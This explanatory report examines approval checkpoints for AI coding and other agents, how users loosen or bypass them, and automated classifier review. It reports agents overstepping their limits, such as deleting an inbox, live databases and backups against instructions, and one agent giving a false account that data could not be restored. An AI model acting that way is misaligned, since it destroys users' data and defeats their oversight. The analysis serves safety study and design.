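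Approval of a plan also can't cover what the agent decides later. Software should compare the agent's actions with the plan and check with the user when the two differ. Many developers would welcome this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when its instructions are ambiguous.

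On long tasks, people may also need to check the work partway through. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that schedules these checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to find an early error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and participants finished tasks 13.54% faster with them. The experiment measured time and preference, so it suggests that checkpoints save time but doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions.

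An agent should ask for separate approval before a step that can't be undone, even if the user has approved the plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to recover from it. The same command may delete a backed-up file or the only copy of a file, but the agent should interrupt the user only for the latter.

At the online shop, the employee who approves a $250 refund should see the order, the customer's complaint and any earlier refunds to the same account. The history matters because a dishonest customer could collect ten refunds of $190, each below the $200 limit. A checkpoint that only compares each payment with the limit would never involve the employee, so the shop could add a rule that counts all refunds to one customer over a month.

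The shop should also test whether the checkpoint works, as Green would require and as Weber and Taneja suggest doing with planted test items. It could add 20 plainly unjustified refund requests to the employee's queue over a few months and cancel any approved ones before money moves. Twenty requests would give only a rough estimate, but if the employee approves 15 of them, the shop can't count on the checkpoint to protect its money. It would then do better to lower the maximum refund the agent can pay, even with approval, than to ask the employee to try harder.

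## Whether users and organisations keep the limits in place

Limits on an AI agent slow work down every day, while the accidents they prevent are rare, so users and their employers always have a reason to loosen the limits. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from coding agents, because vendors can count how often users turn off the approval step.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

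Much of the data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

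Anthropic thinks that experienced users oversee agents differently, not less. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A more pessimistic reading is that oversight decays with familiarity, because the agent usually behaves well, the prompts are tedious, and people stop asking to see what it is about to do. Anthropic concludes that people need to be in a position to intervene, and it advises against laws that require approval of every action.

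The rise in interruptions is the main evidence for Anthropic's view, but it is modest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They interrupt 9% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Users clearly do supervise agents, but mostly to get the work they wanted. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't list preventing a dangerous action among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have had that effect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or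 destructive command.

The comparison by experience also has a selection problem. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have liked automation from the start, so the figures may partly reflect differences between users as well as changes in each user over time.

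If developers replace approval with other forms of oversight, those who grant more autonomy should use more safeguards. In a more direct test of this, Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities with the use of 10 safeguards and found no significant association in any of the 110 pairs, though a survey of 203 people can miss weak associations. Developers who granted more autonomy were also often the ones who approved actions without close review. While 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, only 20% log or audit its actions, so most would struggle to reconstruct what an agent did while they were away.

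Supervision also can't replace approval for every kind of mistake. Auto-approve moves the agent from step 5 of the undersea scale to step 7 at best, so the user finds out about an action only afterwards. Someone watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on a poor design, but may not be able to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

### What users' settings show

Users can also loosen limits bit by bit. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets a type of shell command run without a prompt. A rule for running a project's tests is a sensible use of permission tiers, but one that allows any Python program hardly limits the agent, because such a program can do almost anything.

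In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. It says 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a general programming tool such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. The share of active users with a very broad rule was therefore either 48%, with only 1.5% having written only narrow rules, or about 24%. Even 24% is high for a setting that removes most of the protection, and Anthropic says use of these rules was growing by about a percentage point a week.

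These figures fit the five ways of bypassing a scheme unevenly.

| Way of bypassing | Evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopted | 37% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did not report requiring approval or warnings before risky actions | They may use other safeguards |
| On paper only | Incidents in which a limit existed only as an instruction | Shows that it happens, not how often |
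| Dropped after use | Full auto-approve is twice as common among experienced users; 62% of users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | The 62% combines a drastic step with a mild one |
| Followed without attention | Users approve 97% of prompts | Most prompts are probably harmless |
| Switched off | 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode; very broad allow-rules | Some sessions may run in a sandbox |

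The table omits the 49.5% because writing a narrow rule is a way of using the scheme. Very broad rules are the hardest to notice, because a user who has one is still officially in manual mode and still sees some prompts. A company that only checks which mode its developers use would therefore conclude that its checkpoints were working.

A click on "don't ask again" may also not reflect a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals can come from fatigue or a deadline instead. One of their interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A setting chosen under that kind of pressure stays in force after the deadline has passed.

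Many users say they would keep some limits in place. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. About 22% preferred to answer each request rather than give blanket permission. Most were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment, and isolation is a good reason to relax a limit.

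People don't reliably keep tighter limits when the stakes are higher. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved actions without close review more often than other developers for six of seven types of action. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. Most published schemes set limits according to the task or the risk, but in practice an agent's autonomy seems to depend heavily on who is using it.

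### From manual approval to automated review

Anthropic responded to these habits by changing the default. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview, available first to customers on the team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other apps on those plans would follow a week later, and that it would email administrators at large customers before changing their default.

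OpenAI also offers automated review in Codex, and Cursor, which makes a coding editor with a built-in agent, has a similar mode. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Most blocked actions go back to the agent, which looks for a safer route, and only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user.

Whether Anthropic's change bypasses the original scheme or repairs it depends on what each user was doing before:

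- A user who read every prompt loses a check that worked.
- A user who approved by reflex gets a classifier that, in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, caught far more dangerous commands than people did.
- A user with a very broad allow-rule gains a check, because auto mode sets such rules aside and sends those commands to the classifier. The rule applies again if the user leaves auto mode.
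- A user who worked in bypass mode gains the most, but only by agreeing to switch.

The new default is least certain to reach users who work in bypass mode. It applies automatically to people who had never chosen a mode, who were still on manual approval, so it most reliably removes prompts for users who still had them. People who had chosen another default may see one invitation to switch, and nothing changes for those whose default is pinned.

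Anthropic gave users of bypass mode some reason to switch to auto mode when it stopped charging individual and team customers for the extra computing that the classifier uses. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off. But one customer's experience, reported by Anthropic, can't show how many others switched. The most useful figure would be the share of sessions started in bypass mode since August. A fall well below June's 25% would show that auto mode had brought people back under some control. If the share has hardly moved, auto mode mainly replaced human approval for people who were still giving it.

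For the typical user, the change looks more like a repair, because so many users were already approving prompts by reflex or had written rules to avoid them. It is still a retreat from the original promise that a person would agree to each risky action. Anthropic dropped the part of its scheme that fitted practice worst and kept the permission tiers, like the airlines that dropped their ranking of automation levels but kept written policies.

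### Harm in flagged sessions

Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic compared, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

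These rates cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. At the published rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and about seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Auto mode's advantage disappears if the systems flag its sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That might happen because an agent that runs longer has more chances to trigger a flag.

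The sample also includes only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which may leave out companies with strict confidentiality rules. Users chose their own mode, and the grader was a model that could misjudge what a user wanted. If auto-mode sessions do contain more actions, though, their lower rate per session understates how much lower their rate per action is.

The comparison makes it hard to argue that auto mode caused a surge in serious accidents. But it doesn't establish that switching from manual approval makes a given user safer. It also leaves out bypass mode, in which users have switched everything off, so it can't show how much harm comes from those sessions.

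### What an organisation can fix

Someone with an individual plan can change any of these settings without asking anyone. On business plans, administrators can overrule users and choose the mode in which sessions start. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of approved commands. A default only determines the mode in which a session starts, so an administrator who wants to rule out bypass mode has to forbid it separately.

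Some organisations seem to want limits that their developers can't lift. According to Claude Code Digest (2026), a summary of product changes, Anthropic removed bypass mode from the keyboard shortcut that switches between modes. It did so after large companies refused to deploy an agent whose limits a developer could remove with one keystroke. The digest doesn't name the companies, so this is weak evidence about customers' motives. The change makes bypass mode slightly harder to reach, but anyone who wants it can still use it.

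An organisation can also undo a set of limits without meaning to. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a field study at Microsoft, reports that the company's engineers had two approved command-line agents in the first half of 2026, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Soon after 29 April, the company told most of them that they would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Any permission rules they had written for Claude Code presumably did not carry over. Unless someone rebuilt those rules in the new product, even carefully chosen limits would have lapsed.

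Managers also have a strong reason to prefer looser settings, because they can see the extra output but not the accidents that prompts prevented. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode make 25% more code changes, which would take a team from 40 a week to 50.

The 25% may overstate auto mode's contribution, since productive developers may be more likely to choose it, and a count of changes doesn't measure their size or quality. The Microsoft study independently supports part of the claim. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, engineers who adopted the command-line agents had a lasting increase in the code changes their teams accepted. But the study measured the effect of using an agent, not of loosening its limits.

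Deadlines also push users to review less. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours to deliver something, he or she would test the result and ship it without reading it. The problems may only appear later. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce.

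Some limits may withstand this pressure. People drop checks that slow them down, so a check that runs in the background is more likely to last than one that interrupts them. Gusto has kept the classifier partly because it lets engineers work faster than manual approval did.

### Agents outside software

Evidence from other kinds of work is sparse. Anthropic's February study also examined about a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

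These figures are probably too favourable. A model made the classifications, and Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Customer service, finance and other fields each contributed only a few per cent of the calls, so safeguards could be rare in one of these fields without much effect on the averages. The study is also a single snapshot, so it can't show whether customers loosen their limits over time.

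In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, which suggests that oversight declines as work gets harder. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and experienced users, who grant more freedom, may also attempt harder tasks. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so a user who stops approving steps may have no easy way to catch mistakes later.

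The 0.8% figure is encouraging for anyone who wants users to leave checkpoints on. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions a day and asks only before the irreversible ones would send its user two or three requests, and few people would bother to turn those off. The online shop's agent would have to ask before nearly every refund, because nearly all of them are hard to recover, so the shop also needs a limit based on the amount.

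### Limits that existed only as instructions

Sometimes a limit fails without anyone loosening it, because it was only a request to the agent. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon reported in October 2026 that in 19.2% of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted. Test scenarios may be harder than ordinary work, but several accidents have followed the same pattern.

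In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and her instruction to wait was apparently lost when the software condensed the material to fit the model's memory. The agent began deleting messages. Yue told it to stop, but she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

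This case counts against relying on supervision alone. Yue was an expert, was watching the agent, and tried to intervene, but she had no stop control within reach. She had given the agent more freedom after weeks of good results on an inbox where mistakes didn't matter, and many users probably make that decision the same way.

A better-documented case occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build software by instructing an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

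According to SaaStr, Lemkin had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. But Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and its agent worked directly on the live database. The freeze therefore existed only as instructions in the conversation, although Lemkin believed it was in force.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze.

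Replit has kept the development and live databases separate. According to its current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't change the live one. When a user publishes a new version, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one, but only after Replit has flagged any that could remove data and the user has approved them. A person therefore still checks the step where a mistake would do the most damage. However, the documentation warns that some older apps may still use one database for both purposes.

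In a similar accident in April 2026, a limit applied to people but not to agents. PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses, was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in its staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent deleted the company's live database and its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Railway, which hosted the data, already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website. The interface for other programs had no such delay, according to Railway's account of the accident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's access credential also covered PocketOS's whole account, far more than the task required.

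Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration appeared complete. The company then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to backups. It also promised to make the access that each type of credential gives clearer, because the easiest type to choose had given the agent too much access.

Both companies put the new limit in the system that holds the data. A developer who turns off every prompt in a coding agent still can't make Replit's agent alter the live database, or make Railway erase one immediately. Users also have little reason to remove these limits, because they don't interrupt ordinary work. Some other limits can't avoid causing inconvenience. If the online shop held each refund for 24 hours so that staff could cancel it, honest customers would wait an extra day for their money, and their complaints would give the shop a reason to shorten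 the hold.
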